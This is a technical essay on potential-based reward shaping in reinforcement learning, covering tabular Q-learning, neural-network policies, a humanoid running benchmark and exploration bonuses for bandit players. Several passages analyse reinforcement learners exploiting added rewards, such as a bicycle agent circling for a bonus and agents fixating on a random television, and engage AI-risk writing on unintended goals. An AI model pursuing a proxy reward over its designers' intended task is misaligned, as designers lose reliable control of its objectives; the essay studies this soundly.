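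Since Φ(s′) is the same for every next action, it comes out of the maximum as γΦ(s′), and the second expression equals the first. Both learners therefore change the same entry by the same amount. The tables still differ by Φ(s), so the same argument applies to the next step.

Wiewiora's second theorem shows that both learners choose their next action with the same probabilities if they use the same rule and it depends only on the differences between Q-values in a state. Wiewiora calls such rules advantage-based. The result holds because, within any one state, the two tables differ by the same number for every action. Most common rules are advantage-based. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, and an ε-greedy agent does the same except for occasional random moves. The softmax rule chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value, and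 adding a constant to every Q-value multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels. A rule that chose actions in proportion to the Q-values themselves would break the equivalence.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) objects in an appendix that shaping and starting values have the same effect only under "unrealistically strict conditions", namely when both learners see the same sequence of samples. This condition is weaker than it sounds. Two learners with the same history choose their next action with the same probabilities, and the environment responds to both in the same way, so any given history is as likely for one as for the other. If they also used the same random numbers, they would take the same steps through the corridor. The stricter requirements are a separate table entry for each state and action, an advantage-based rule for choosing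 actions, and a potential that stays fixed. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no single set of starting values can reproduce the effect of a potential that changes during training.

The equivalence gives a more intuitive reason for the 1999 theorem. Q-learning can reach the optimal Q-values from any starting table, so a bonus that is equivalent to a different starting table cannot change which policy is best. No starting table could reproduce the bonus that sent the simulated bicycle in circles, because the bicycle collected that bonus on every lap, whereas a learner corrects a mistaken starting value as it gains experience.

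This also explains why the potential must be zero where an episode ends. The agent takes no action after reaching the goal, so it never updates a value for it, and a wrong starting value there would never be corrected.

Some changes to the reward have the same effect as changing the starting values. Müller and Kudenko note that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 0.1 per step corresponds to a potential of 1. In a task that never ends, an agent that receives this penalty behaves exactly like an unpenalised agent whose table starts 1 higher throughout. Both agents lower their estimates of whatever they try, and so go on to try something else. The equivalence fails in a task that ends, because shaping would also have to subtract the potential on the last step.

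### How long the starting values last

Shaping affects a tabular Q-learner only as a change of starting values would, so its influence on behaviour fades if the agent tries every action in every state often enough. The number of tries needed depends on the learning rate. With a constant α of 0.1, an entry's starting value keeps 35% of its weight after 10 updates and about 0.5% after 50. *Optimistic Initial Values*, a reader's notes on a standard textbook, describes the resulting bias as permanent but shrinking. If α instead falls as 1/t, 1/(t + 1) and so on, the notes *Learning rate that does not start at 1* suggest treating the starting value as the average of t − 1 earlier samples that no longer matter. Starting at α = 1 discards the starting value at the first update.

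Even then, the fresh estimate includes the highest entry for the next state, which may still be a starting value. A wrong guess can therefore persist in a state the agent visits often because the agent has seldom visited the next one.

Suppose the second square of the corridor has a side room, where the only possible action is to step back out. The room's optimal value is 0.81, but the designer gives it a potential of 2, while setting Φ = V\* everywhere else. The preset learner starts with 0.9 in every entry for the second square, so all actions there are tied at first. If it tries the room, the entry for that action rises to 0.99, and a greedy learner with α = 0.1 then keeps going in and out. Each visit slightly lowers the room's own entry, but it takes 48 round trips before the learner rates entering the room below walking on.

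A shaped learner that starts from zero makes the same 48 trips, although each trip loses 0.29 in shaping reward before discounting. If training stopped after 30 trips, the agent would shuttle between the square and the room forever. Walking to the goal would still be the optimal policy, but the bad potential would still affect what the trained agent does. In a room the agent had never entered, by contrast, every action would still have the same table entry, and Φ would give the agent no preference among them.

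Starting values can also slow learning far more than this. Wiewiora cites earlier results for tasks in which an agent has to find a goal. If its Q-values start below the optimal ones, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic starting values and a deterministic environment, it grows only polynomially.

Müller and Kudenko tested how much the Q-table's starting values matter when the potential is ideal, Φ = V\*. Their Q-learner had to cross a 25-by-25 grid from one corner to the opposite one. When the entries all started at 1 or all at −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 training steps. When they all started at 0, it learned quickly, although its performance took longer to settle.

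Their explanation starts with the first update in an untouched part of the table, where every entry equals some number q. The bracket is the shaped reward plus γq − q, so the entry rises only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)q. In the corridor with Φ = V\*, a correct step earns a shaped reward of 0, and staying put in the first square earns −0.081. If q is 1, the threshold is 0.1, so even a correct step lowers its entry and the agent tries the alternatives. If q is −1, the threshold is −0.1, so staying put raises its entry and a greedy agent repeats the mistake.

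One can correct such a mismatch by adding a constant to the potential of every state except those where an episode ends, but this can reward the agent for running out of time. In Müller and Kudenko's grid world, with a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.95, the correction for a table that starts at 0 lowers each of these potentials by 20 and so adds 20 to the reward for the last step of any episode. Episodes ended after 250 steps even if the agent had not reached the goal, and it received the extra 20 then too. In some runs the agent learned the task very quickly, but in others it kept returning to the square where an episode had once run out of time and did not converge within the 250,000 training steps. With unlimited training, it should have reached the goal in every run.

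### Reading values from the table

The remaining difference between the shaped and preset learners is in the numbers they store. In the corridor, the optimal values of the three squares are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With Φ = V\* and a potential of 0 at the goal, stepping forward from the first square earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and the step from the second square also earns 0. The last step earns the task reward of 1 and loses a potential of 1, which again makes 0. Staying put in the first square earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081. These are the Q-values that the learners approach after enough training:

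| Square and action | Preset learner | Shaped, Φ = V\* | Shaped, Φ = 2V\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, forward | 0.81 | 0 | −0.81 |
| First, stay | 0.729 | −0.081 | −0.891 |
| Second, forward | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Second, back | 0.729 | −0.171 | −1.071 |
| Third, forward | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Third, back | 0.81 | −0.19 | −1.19 |

All three agents walk straight to the goal. Suppose an observer took the highest entry in each square as a measure of what the agent values. The observer would conclude that the preset learner likes being near the goal and that the learner shaped with V\* does not care where it is. Yet if the shaped learner's table started at zero, these two have behaved identically since their first step. With twice the potential, the third square has the lowest value in the corridor, and the observer might conclude that the agent dislikes being near the goal.

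This is a problem for a view held by some writers on AI risk. *My AGI Threat Model*, a blog post about how future AI systems might pursue unintended goals, identifies an agent's goals with "things flagged as high-value by its value function". The post is about an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and is far more complex than a tabular learner. But if this were true of value functions in general, potential-based shaping could give an agent almost any goals without changing what it does.

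Comparing the learners' rewards instead does not help. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024) describes a "simple reward theory", on which valuing something means experiencing reward in situations connected with it. On reaching the goal, the preset learner receives a reward of 1 and the learner shaped with V\* receives 0, so the theory would imply that only the preset learner values the goal.

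A natural reply is that the agent's choices depend only on differences between actions, so only those differences can express what it values. They are the same in every column of the table, with stepping forward ahead by 0.081 in the first square, 0.171 in the second and 0.19 in the third. The reply also covers preferences between places. If the designer added a button in the first square that moved the agent directly to the third, the shaped learners would receive a shaping reward for this jump too, and after training all three agents would prefer the button to walking by 0.09.

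*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, if the dynamics and γ are known, a policy's Q-values determine the reward function except for how it divides an action's reward among the possible next states. The advantages also leave the potential undetermined. An observer can therefore identify which potential the designer used from the full Q-table, but not from the advantages alone. The potential is a detail of how the agent was trained and has no bearing on what this agent would choose.

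Whether the change in values matters depends on how the agent uses them. It can matter if the agent plans by comparing the values of states. Suppose an engineer gave the state values from the last column to a planner that adds them to the original task reward. In the second square, stepping forward would score 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 and stepping back would score 0.9 × (−0.81) = −0.729, so the planner would move away from the goal. The values guide the planner correctly only if it adds them to the shaped reward.

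Another approach is to look at how the numbers change. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, a post about a similar kind of planning agent, treats each update to the value function as an update to the agent's desires. By this measure the shaped and preset learners acquire the same desires and differ only in their starting numbers, since their updates are all equal by Wiewiora's first theorem. The post also considers stopping such updates early, so that an agent does not learn to exploit errors in its reward, but warns that the result would then depend on the path training took. The learner with the side room is a small example, since stopping its updates early preserves the designer's error.

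Aronowitz thinks that neither reward nor Q-values can fully capture what a human values, because values also shape how people divide up the possibilities. Her example is Masha, who has given up the religious law she grew up with but still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy for lunch. Aronowitz allows that in some artificial agents the division only reflects the reward, as when a designer chooses a map of a maze to suit the task. The corridor learners all divide their world into the same three squares, so if they have this part of valuing, it doesn't differ between them.

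### Where the proof stops

However, the way an agent divides its world into states limits the equivalence. Wiewiora proved the equivalence for Q-learning with a table and stated that it extends to Sarsa and related methods, including those that pass each correction back to earlier actions, as the bicycle agent's method did. For tasks with separate, countable states, Wiewiora advises putting the potential into the starting table and leaving the reward unchanged.

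With continuous states there is no table, so the designer would need a continuous function to set the starting values. Wiewiora suggested that shaping may still help there, and also for an agent with a restricted representation of its state. Suppose the corridor agent cannot tell the first two squares apart and has to use one row of entries for both. The row cannot start at both 0.81 and 0.9, so the preset learner cannot be built. The designer can tell the squares apart, though, and can still give the correct shaping reward in each. Stepping forward is then worth 0 from either square, which a single entry can store exactly. Without shaping, no single number is right for both. Shaping has changed what the agent can learn, which a starting value in the same table could not do. Wiewiora left the analysis of such cases, which include every agent that uses a neural network in place of a table,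 to future research.

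## A simulated humanoid robot: shaping when the learner is a neural network

A humanoid robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so an agent that controls it uses a neural network instead of a table. Each change to the network's weights can alter the agent's behaviour in states it has never visited. For such an agent, a different argument replaces Wiewiora's proof, with a stronger conclusion but an assumed form of training that engineers can only approximate. Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested shaping under realistic conditions in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, using a simulated robot that had to learn to run.

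### The same gradient for every network

Write θ for the weights of a policy network and J(θ) for the expected return of the resulting policy. Potential-based shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same constant, the average potential of the starting states:

J_shaped(θ) = J(θ) − E[Φ(s₀)]

Subtracting a constant from a function does not change its slope, so the gradient, which collects the slopes of J with respect to every weight, is the same with and without shaping:

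∇J_shaped(θ) = ∇J(θ)

Gradient ascent trains a network by repeatedly moving its weights a small step along the gradient. If a shaped and an unshaped run start with the same weights, they take the same first step and therefore the same steps after it, so they produce the same network however long training lasts.

This is training-level invariance, and it holds even if training stops far from an optimum. It also holds out of distribution, because two identical networks behave identically on any input. In the earlier example of a target under a lamp, a robot trained this way with shaping would be as likely to follow the lamp in a new room as one trained without it.

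Having the same gradient everywhere is a much stronger property than having the same optimal policies. In the corridor with four squares, a bonus of 1 for each step right would keep the direct walk optimal. But it would add the expected number of steps right, which depends on θ, to J(θ), so even training with exact gradients would take θ along a different path.

Practical methods usually follow a slightly different direction, which Schulman and colleagues write as

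g = E[ Σ A(s_t, a_t) ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

Here A is the advantage, and the gradient of log π is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen action more likely. Following g therefore makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. Shaping doesn't change any policy's advantages, so it doesn't change g either.

### Noise in the estimates

A program cannot average over every possible run, so it estimates the gradient from a sample. Shaping can change how widely these estimates vary, even though their average stays the same.

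Suppose a robot makes a single choice. Stepping forward earns 1, stepping aside earns 0, and either ends the run. The policy has one weight θ and steps forward with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Its expected return is p, and the slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), or 0.25 when p is 0.5. The simplest estimate of this slope multiplies the return by the gradient of log π, which is 0.5 for stepping forward and −0.5 for stepping aside. With a potential of zero at the end, the results are:

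| Potential at the start | Return, forward | Return, aside | Estimate, forward | Estimate, aside | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a potential of −1, stepping aside gives a positive return, so a robot that happens to step aside becomes more likely to do it again. A potential of 0.5, which is the policy's own value, removes the noise. On average over many samples, all three robots learn at the same rate.

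Shaped and unshaped runs can produce different networks through noise alone, just as runs with different random seeds can. A useful way to test whether shaping has altered an agent is therefore to check if the difference between shaped and unshaped runs exceeds the usual variation between seeds.

### A critic with a different function to learn

Most current methods reduce noise by comparing each reward with a critic's prediction, using the temporal-difference error δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). In a shaped run, the correct critic is V − Φ, and the potentials cancel out of δ just as they did in the tabular learner's updates. They cancel even if V is wrong, as long as the shaped critic is wrong by the same amount. An engineer could guarantee this by subtracting Φ(s) from the output of the shaped run's critic network. With the same random numbers, the two runs would then make identical updates, so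 shaping would no longer speed up learning.

Both critics usually start with outputs near zero. For the shaped critic, this means initially estimating that V equals Φ, much like the starting values of a tabular learner. But a network also spreads each correction to similar states, so the two critics can keep making different errors. The shaped critic has a nearly flat function to learn if the potential closely follows V, but if the potential has sharp jumps that V lacks, the critic must reproduce those jumps to cancel them. The critic must also receive the shaped reward throughout training, so the software in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* adds F before the training library reads the reward.

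The effect of the critic's errors on the policy depends on how the program combines temporal-difference errors. Generalised advantage estimation, the method of Schulman and colleagues, adds them up with a parameter λ between 0 and 1:

Â_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

They point out that this is a form of shaping. Each δ is the task reward after shaping with Φ = V, where V is the critic's current estimate, and the sum discounts these shaped rewards by γλ instead of γ. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the values in the humanoid experiment, the combined factor is about 0.94, so rewards count for little beyond a few dozen steps, instead of a few hundred at 0.99.

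If the critic is exact, the steeper discount causes no bias. The first δ already contains the whole expected effect of the action, and the later ones average zero. If the critic is wrong by e(s) in state s, collecting the terms shows that the estimated advantage is off by

−e(s_t) + γ(1 − λ) [ e(s_{t+1}) + γλ e(s_{t+2}) + … ]

The first term is the same for every action, so on average it does not affect the policy. The other terms depend on where the action leads. At these settings, an error of 1 in the value of the next state changes the estimate by about 0.05. Setting λ = 1 removes the bias but makes the estimates much noisier.

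If the shaped and unshaped critics make different errors, their policies receive different updates even on average. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as more harmful than noise because it can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited samples. Accurate critics would remove the difference in updates, but the two policies may have already diverged by the time the critics become accurate.

### When the policy and critic share layers

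Many agents use one network for both the policy and the critic, with shared early layers and separate outputs. The shared layers learn partly from the critic's errors, so shaping affects them directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that if the critic's training dominates, the shared layers may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy.

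Features that predict value can also generalise poorly to new situations. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared agents whose policy and critic shared a network with agents that had a separate network for each. The agents were trained with PPO on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. With separate networks, the policy's layers contained 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, while the critic's contained 35% more. The paper also proves an upper limit on how much worse a policy can do on new levels, and this limit is lower when the policy's layers contain less information about the level. An agent that recognises a level may learn a rule that works only there, such as rejecting every triangle on an assembly line whenever the line holds three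 objects.

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly reports that agents trained on more levels had less accurate critics at the end of training but generalised better. The number of levels may explain both, so the correlation is only weak evidence that accurate value prediction harms generalisation.

These results suggest how shaping could change what a robot pursues out of distribution. Suppose the designer of the robot with the lamp uses the brightness of its camera image as the potential. The critic then has to track brightness to predict V − Φ. If the critic shares layers with the policy, brightness becomes an easy feature for the policy to use, and the robot may learn to steer by the lamp. If Φ is close to V, the critic has little left to predict and so less need to track the lamp. This is a conjecture, because the experiments varied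 the network and its training objectives rather than the potential.

Separate networks prevent this effect, but the critic still influences the policy's updates. Garcin and colleagues found that a separate critic tends to bias these updates toward making its predictions easier, which changes the data the agent collects. Some extra training objectives improved the critic's predictions but prevented the agent from converging to the optimal policy.

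### Rewards that no longer cancel

In other cases the equation for J_shaped fails, and even exact gradient training gives a different result. One cause is the term γ^N Φ(s_N) left over when an episode ends with a non-zero potential. The policy influences s_N, so this term can add to the gradient. Suppose the robot with a single choice ends with a potential of 0 if it steps forward and 2 if it steps aside. With γ = 0.9, its expected shaped return is p + 1.8(1 − p) − Φ(s₀), which falls by 0.8 for each unit increase in p, while the unshaped return rises by 1. Exact gradient ascent would therefore teach the robot to step aside, which earns no unshaped reward.

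Setting the potential of a run's final state to zero corrects the slope. Grześ points out that this also applies to any state where a time limit stops the run, although the same state can keep its usual potential in runs that continue past it.

Training software often cuts a run into short stretches and uses the critic's estimate for the rest of the return. The potential should keep its usual value at such a cut, because an accurate critic trained on the shaped reward estimates the rest of the return as V(s_N) − Φ(s_N), and the −Φ(s_N) cancels the potential left over from the shaping rewards before the cut. If the software also set the potential to zero there, the agent would lose reward for being in a promising state when the cut happened.

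Some programs clip every reward to between −1 and 1, which can also break the cancellation. Without discounting, if a robot climbs three steps, each raising its potential by 1, and then jumps down, lowering it by 3, the shaping rewards add up to zero. With clipping, the jump's reward is −1 instead of −3, so each round trip earns 2, and the robot has a reward loop like the bicycle's. Dividing all rewards by the same number preserves the cancellation but can make the task reward too small relative to other parts of the training objective, such as a bonus for acting randomly. Bahrpeyma suggests tracking the task and shaping rewards separately and, where appropriate, rescaling them separately.

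### Teaching the humanoid to run

Jeon and colleagues used a simulation of the MIT Humanoid with its arms fixed, leaving the policy to control ten leg joints. The policy was a network with three layers of 256 units. A hundred times a second, it took in 38 numbers, such as joint positions, body height and the commanded speed, and output target positions for the joints. Each training run used PPO on 4,096 simulated robots at once and took about half an hour. The researchers varied the friction and gave the robots random pushes.

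The baseline reward mainly rewarded the robot for matching the commanded speed and turning rate. It also penalized jerky movement, high torques and events such as losing balance. The researchers then added three posture terms, for keeping the torso upright, the body at a height of 0.6 metres, and the legs straight and symmetrical. In the direct version, the robot received these terms as rewards at every step. In the potential-based version, it received only the change in each term from one step to the next. The researchers trained ten agents with each version and ten with the baseline reward alone, then compared all thirty on the baseline reward.

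All three groups reached similar performance. The potential-based agents learned slightly faster and ended with slightly higher baseline rewards, while the direct agents ended slightly below those with no posture terms. The variance between runs was 0.95 with potential-based terms, 1.91 with direct terms and 2.03 with neither. With only ten runs per group, a twofold difference in variance could easily be due to chance.

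The two kinds of shaping differed more when the researchers varied the weight of each posture term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Performance changed far less with the potential-based terms than with the direct ones. When the direct terms had large weights, the agents held the rewarded posture even when it made them run worse. Rewarding an upright torso did the most harm, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

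The agents' body heights show a similar contrast. With direct terms, the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the 0.6 metres that the designers had chosen by hand, as if that height were part of its task. With potential-based terms, it averaged 0.639 metres and still ran slightly better by the baseline measure.

These agents did not have the full guarantee, however. Jeon and colleagues found training unstable when they discounted the next potential, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward while PPO discounted future rewards by 0.99. Because the two discount factors differ, the shaping reward includes an extra 0.01 Φ(s′) at every step, a small direct bonus for good posture. A robot that holds a potential of 1 forever collects a discounted total of 1 from this bonus, as much as it earns once for raising the potential from 0 to 1. The bonus also grows with the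 weight of the posture term, so the invariance theorem alone cannot explain why rescaling had so little effect.

A calculation by Müller and Kudenko suggests why the discounted form may have been unstable. If the potential is positive, an improvement gets a negative shaping reward unless it exceeds (1 − γ)/γ times the current potential. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.9, the threshold is about 0.009 per step. At a hundred steps a second, the potential would have to rise by about 0.9 per second before the robot got a positive shaping reward. The immediate reward therefore discourages slower improvements, even though they are still better when judged by the correct total return.

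The leftover bonus also makes the change in gait hard to interpret. Agents trained with only the baseline reward often failed in fast turns and tended to run with their legs turned inward, probably because this made them more stable from side to side early in training. Both versions of the posture terms straightened the legs. Under exact gradient training with matching discount factors, the potential-based terms could not have changed the gait. The leftover bonus may have straightened the legs, or the shaping may have led training to a better gait that the baseline agents had not found. The baseline agents earned less baseline reward, which is consistent with the second explanation, but the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

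### Shifting and learning the potential

Müller and Kudenko also tested their constant shift of the potential on a deep Q-network, which replaces a Q-learner's table with a neural network. Shifting the potential by b/(γ − 1) adds b to the reward at every step except the last, where it subtracts the whole shift. They used γ = 0.99 and ten training runs for each value of b.

In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, and each step earns −1. The potential was the car's speed. Setting b = 1 cancels the −1 on every ordinary step and adds 100 for reaching the top. Only agents with b = 0 and b = 1 learned to solve the task reliably, and b = 1 gave the best policies.

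In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 for each step until it fails. The potential was higher when the pole was more upright. With b at or below zero, shaped agents learned faster and better than unshaped ones. With every positive b tested, performance stayed close to zero. A shift of b = 1, for instance, would give an extra 100 for the step on which the pole falls. Balancing would still have the higher total return, but an untrained network that predicts values near zero gets a large reward for dropping the pole long before it can learn that balancing earns more.

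The height of the potential just before the goal matters for the same reason. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* trains a potential on a vision-language model's judgements of which of two images is closer to the goal. The potential never exceeds 0.9, while the goal reward is 1, so the last step always earns at least 0.1. If the potential just before the goal were 1.5, the agent's first success would earn −0.5.

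The same system recomputes the shaping rewards of stored experience whenever its potential changes. Bahrpeyma explains that if it updates both potentials in a stored step, the step fits ordinary shaping with the latest potential, although the critic's target changes with every update. If it updates only the second potential, the terms no longer cancel.

An agent can also supply its own potential. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) set Φ to η times the agent's current estimate of V. They proved that a tabular learner converges with this changing potential if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). Its values end up divided by 1 + η, but the best actions stay the same. On 40 Atari games, this shaping improved the median learning speed over 10 million steps, and η of about 2 worked best overall. With γ = 0.99, the proof covers η only up to about 0.005,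 so the best setting was far outside the proven range. Their game-by-game comparison is also biased in the method's favor, because it uses the best non-zero η for each game.

Shaping made a bigger difference in *MAPL* (2026), which uses preference learning to train robots to walk. Removing the potential difference slowed learning and reduced final performance in all four locomotion tasks. But adding it to two competing methods often destabilized training or made it level off early, possibly because their learned rewards were poorly structured.

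### Which differences can last

Some of these effects may only change how long training takes. If every long enough run finds the same behaviour, a noisier gradient or a worse critic only delays it. But many robot tasks have several solutions with similar returns, and the data an agent gathers early can determine which one it learns.

Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026) show this in *MPC-Injection* by changing the data while keeping the reward the same. They trained a simulated two-legged walker whose reward depended only on the speed of its torso. Left to explore alone, it learned to scoot along with its torso dragging on the ground. When experience from a controller that walked upright made up 25% of its stored data, the agent learned to walk upright in all five runs with each of two algorithms, for a similar return. In a four-legged robot, replacing data from a trotting controller with data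 from a bounding one was alone enough to change the learned gait from trotting to bounding.

Shaping can change what the agent tries, although it does not insert another controller's experience. The usual size of this effect is unclear. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) uses a measure of exploration efficiency that, for tabular agents, depends on the reward only through the returns of policies. Shaping leaves this measure unchanged, which is surprising given how often shaping helps in practice. One explanation is that the measure omits the agent's initial estimates, which account for all the benefit a tabular Q-learner gets from a fixed potential.

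The departures from exact gradient training therefore differ in what they can do to the final agent:

| Departure | With unlimited training and accurate estimates | Possible lasting effect |
|---|---|---|
| Noisier or less noisy gradients | Same average update | A different solution, as with a new random seed |
| Critic learns V − Φ | Same average update | A different solution if early errors steer the policy towards it |
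| Constant shift of the potential, zero at the end | Same optimal policies | Failure to learn the task within the training budget |
| Different exploration | Same optimal policies | A different gait or route with a similar return |
| Layers shared with the critic | Same optimal policies, if the network can represent them | Different behaviour out of distribution |
| Non-zero final potential, clipped rewards or mismatched discounts | Possibly different optimal policies | Pursuit of the added reward itself |

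Only the last row involves a change in the objective, and a designer can find that change by checking the reward code. The effect of shared layers is the hardest to detect because two agents can behave identically in every training room while one relies on the target and the other on the lamp.

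## Bandit players and Mountain Car: bonuses for exploration

The humanoid robot's posture terms were based on rough knowledge of how a good runner holds itself. When designers don't know what progress looks like, they often reward the agent for exploring, which researchers call intrinsic motivation. A novelty bonus rewards visits to unfamiliar states, for example with 1/n on the nth visit to a state. A surprise bonus, also called curiosity, grows with the error of a model that the agent trains to predict what happens next. An entropy bonus rewards varied behaviour.

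The 1999 theorem does not cover these bonuses because it applies to added rewards that depend only on the step the agent has just taken. A novelty bonus depends on the agent's history, the full record of states, actions and rewards so far. For example, entering a room earns a large bonus the first time and almost nothing the hundredth. Since the same step can earn different amounts, R + F is no longer a reward function over the original states.

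Such a bonus may not fade as the agent learns its surroundings, although designers expect it to. Forbes and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Yuri Burda and colleagues, who put a television showing random images in a simulated maze. Agents with a surprise bonus stayed to watch it, because no model can learn to predict a random image. A programmer who trained an agent to play Pokémon had similar trouble with the game's unpredictable bushes.

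Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, reproduced the problem in a row of eight states. The agent starts at one end, and the only task reward, worth 1, is at the other. In the second and third states it can watch television, which moves it to one of those two at random. A model that predicts the most frequent outcome so far stays wrong about half the time, however long the agent watches. Once the bonus was large enough to average 1 per step of watching, the agent reliably learned to watch television instead of collecting the task reward. Rewarding predictability instead can leave an agent staring at a blank wall.

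### Making experience part of the state

Lidayan and colleagues use a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, a model in which the agent starts out unsure which task it faces. Each state pairs the physical state s with the history h of everything the agent has experienced. A policy over these pairs chooses actions based on all past experience, so it is a complete learning algorithm. The best policy has the highest expected return over the agent's whole life, including the time it spends learning, when its tasks come from a given distribution.

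Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where each step of eating is worth 21. Moving to a nearby bush costs 5. Eating at the bush has a 10% chance of being worth 150 per step; otherwise the bush is bare. With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed forever returns 420. An algorithm that compares only fixed plans calculates a return of 280 for moving to the bush permanently, so it never leaves the weed. The best learning algorithm goes to the bush and comes back if it is bare, for an expected return of 600.

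The value of each pair of state and history then has two parts. The value of opportunity is what the physical state would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing, and the value of information is what the history adds. Many common algorithms neglect the value of information, and an exploration bonus can make up for this. The television supplies endless information, but the surprise bonus for it is misleading because information that never improves a later decision has zero value.

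A potential can also depend on the history. If h′ is the history h with one more step added, the shaping reward is:

F(h′) = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h)

Lidayan and colleagues prove a counterpart of the 1999 theorem for added rewards of this form. With such a reward, the best learning algorithm under shaping is also the best for the original tasks. No other form guarantees this for all tasks. The proof of sufficiency uses the same telescoping sum, taken over the agent's whole lifetime, which leaves only the potential of the initial history.

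The history includes rewards, so a bonus could alter the state on which it depends. The theorem therefore assumes that the history contains only task rewards. The learner never observes the bonus, which goes only to the procedure that trains the learner.

### A player that never receives the bonus

This arrangement occurs in meta-learning, where an outer algorithm trains an agent that itself learns during use. Lidayan and colleagues tested it on two-armed bandits, games in which a player repeatedly chooses between two arms. One arm pays out with probability 0.1 and the other with 0.9. The player has ten pulls and isn't told which arm is which. The player is a neural network with a memory, and its inputs at each step are the last arm it pulled, whether that arm paid out, and how many pulls remain. Over many games, the outer algorithm adjusts the network to increase its total payout.

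Because the two probabilities add up to 1, a loss on one arm is as informative as a win on the other. The best player pulls whichever arm is more likely to be the good one. Early in training, players tried both arms too often, so Lidayan and colleagues rewarded persistence. They counted how many times the player had pulled the first arm to pay out in that game, and used the count either directly as a bonus or as a potential.

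With the direct bonus, the players learned to persist too much. Their regret, the expected payout lost by pulling the worse arm, never reached the lowest possible level. Suppose the first pull pays and the bonus at each later pull is the count after that pull. Staying with the arm for the other nine pulls earns bonuses of 2, 3 and so on up to 10, or 54 in total, while switching for good earns 9. The better arm pays only 7.2 more than the worse one over nine pulls, so the bonus outweighs any gain from switching. If the arm then fails to pay twice, it has a 90% chance of being the worse one, but staying still earns more shaped reward.

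When the same count served as a potential, set to zero after the tenth pull, every strategy earned the same total shaping reward. With the discount factor of 0.8 that Lidayan and colleagues used, pulling the first winning arm again immediately earned 0.8 more shaping reward than pulling the other arm, except on the last pull. This difference discouraged needless switching. On average over ten random seeds, players trained with the potential reached low regret sooner than unshaped players and still ended with an optimal strategy.

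The experiment bears closely on whether shaping changes what a trained agent values, because the bandit player never receives or observes the bonus. The bicycle's learning algorithm was rewarded for each approach to the target, so the circling could be explained as pursuit of that reward. The bandit player's only feedback is the payout, yet the direct bonus still gave it a lasting tendency to stay with the first winner. This tendency is part of the trained network and would remain after the outer algorithm had stopped. When the same count was used as a potential, the final players had no harmful tendency of this kind.

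The direct bonus might have given the player a mistaken belief instead of a new value. A player that greatly overestimated how often the first winner is the good arm would also persist too long. Long losing runs could help separate the two explanations. After one win and five losses on an arm, the odds are 6,561 to 1 that it is the worse one, so if a player kept pulling it, that would be hard to explain by overconfidence alone. The published results give average regret and the average number of arms tried, which do not show what players did after such runs.

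The test games also came from the training distribution, with the same two probabilities and the same ten pulls. Players that are equally good in these games can perform differently in others. After one win and one loss on the same arm, the two arms are equally likely to be the good one, so staying and switching are equally good. A potential that favours persistence could therefore leave the player with a habit of staying, without lowering its average winnings in training. In new games where one arm pays half the time and the other always pays, a single loss would prove that the player had the worse arm, and a player that stayed out of habit would win less often. The theorem does not rule this out, and the experiment did not test for it.

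### Potentials that never fall

Most reinforcement learning is not meta-learning. An ordinary algorithm looks for a policy that depends only on the physical state and does well within a single episode, while the history keeps growing throughout training. Over an episode of N steps that begins with history h and ends with history h_N, the shaping rewards add up to:

γ^N Φ(h_N) − Φ(h)

The policy influences what the agent has experienced by the end of the episode, so the first term can distort the agent's choices. For example, if Φ were the current prediction error, the agent would gain by ending each episode in front of the television. Bahrpeyma warns more generally that invariance in a task whose states include the learner's history does not imply invariance in the original task.

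Lidayan and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for potentials that have an upper limit and never decrease during training. For every ε > 0, there is a training step after which any policy that maximises the shaped return comes within ε of the best possible task return. This is because such a potential must eventually level off. From some point on, the policies that the algorithm produces can raise it by less than ε, so they cannot gain more than ε from the bonus.

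The guarantee does not specify when this point comes, and a bonus can favour a worse policy until then. Even after that, it covers only optimal policies, within a margin of error, so it applies only if training finds a policy that maximises the shaped return.

The simplest test had 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10 at each pull. The potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried, which can never fall or exceed 100. Across 32 seeds, agents with this potential tried more levers on average than agents without a bonus, and they still learned to pull the correct lever every time. If an agent tries all 100, the potential stops changing, and with γ = 0.9 every further pull of any lever gets a shaping reward of −10, so the bonus no longer affects which lever the agent chooses.

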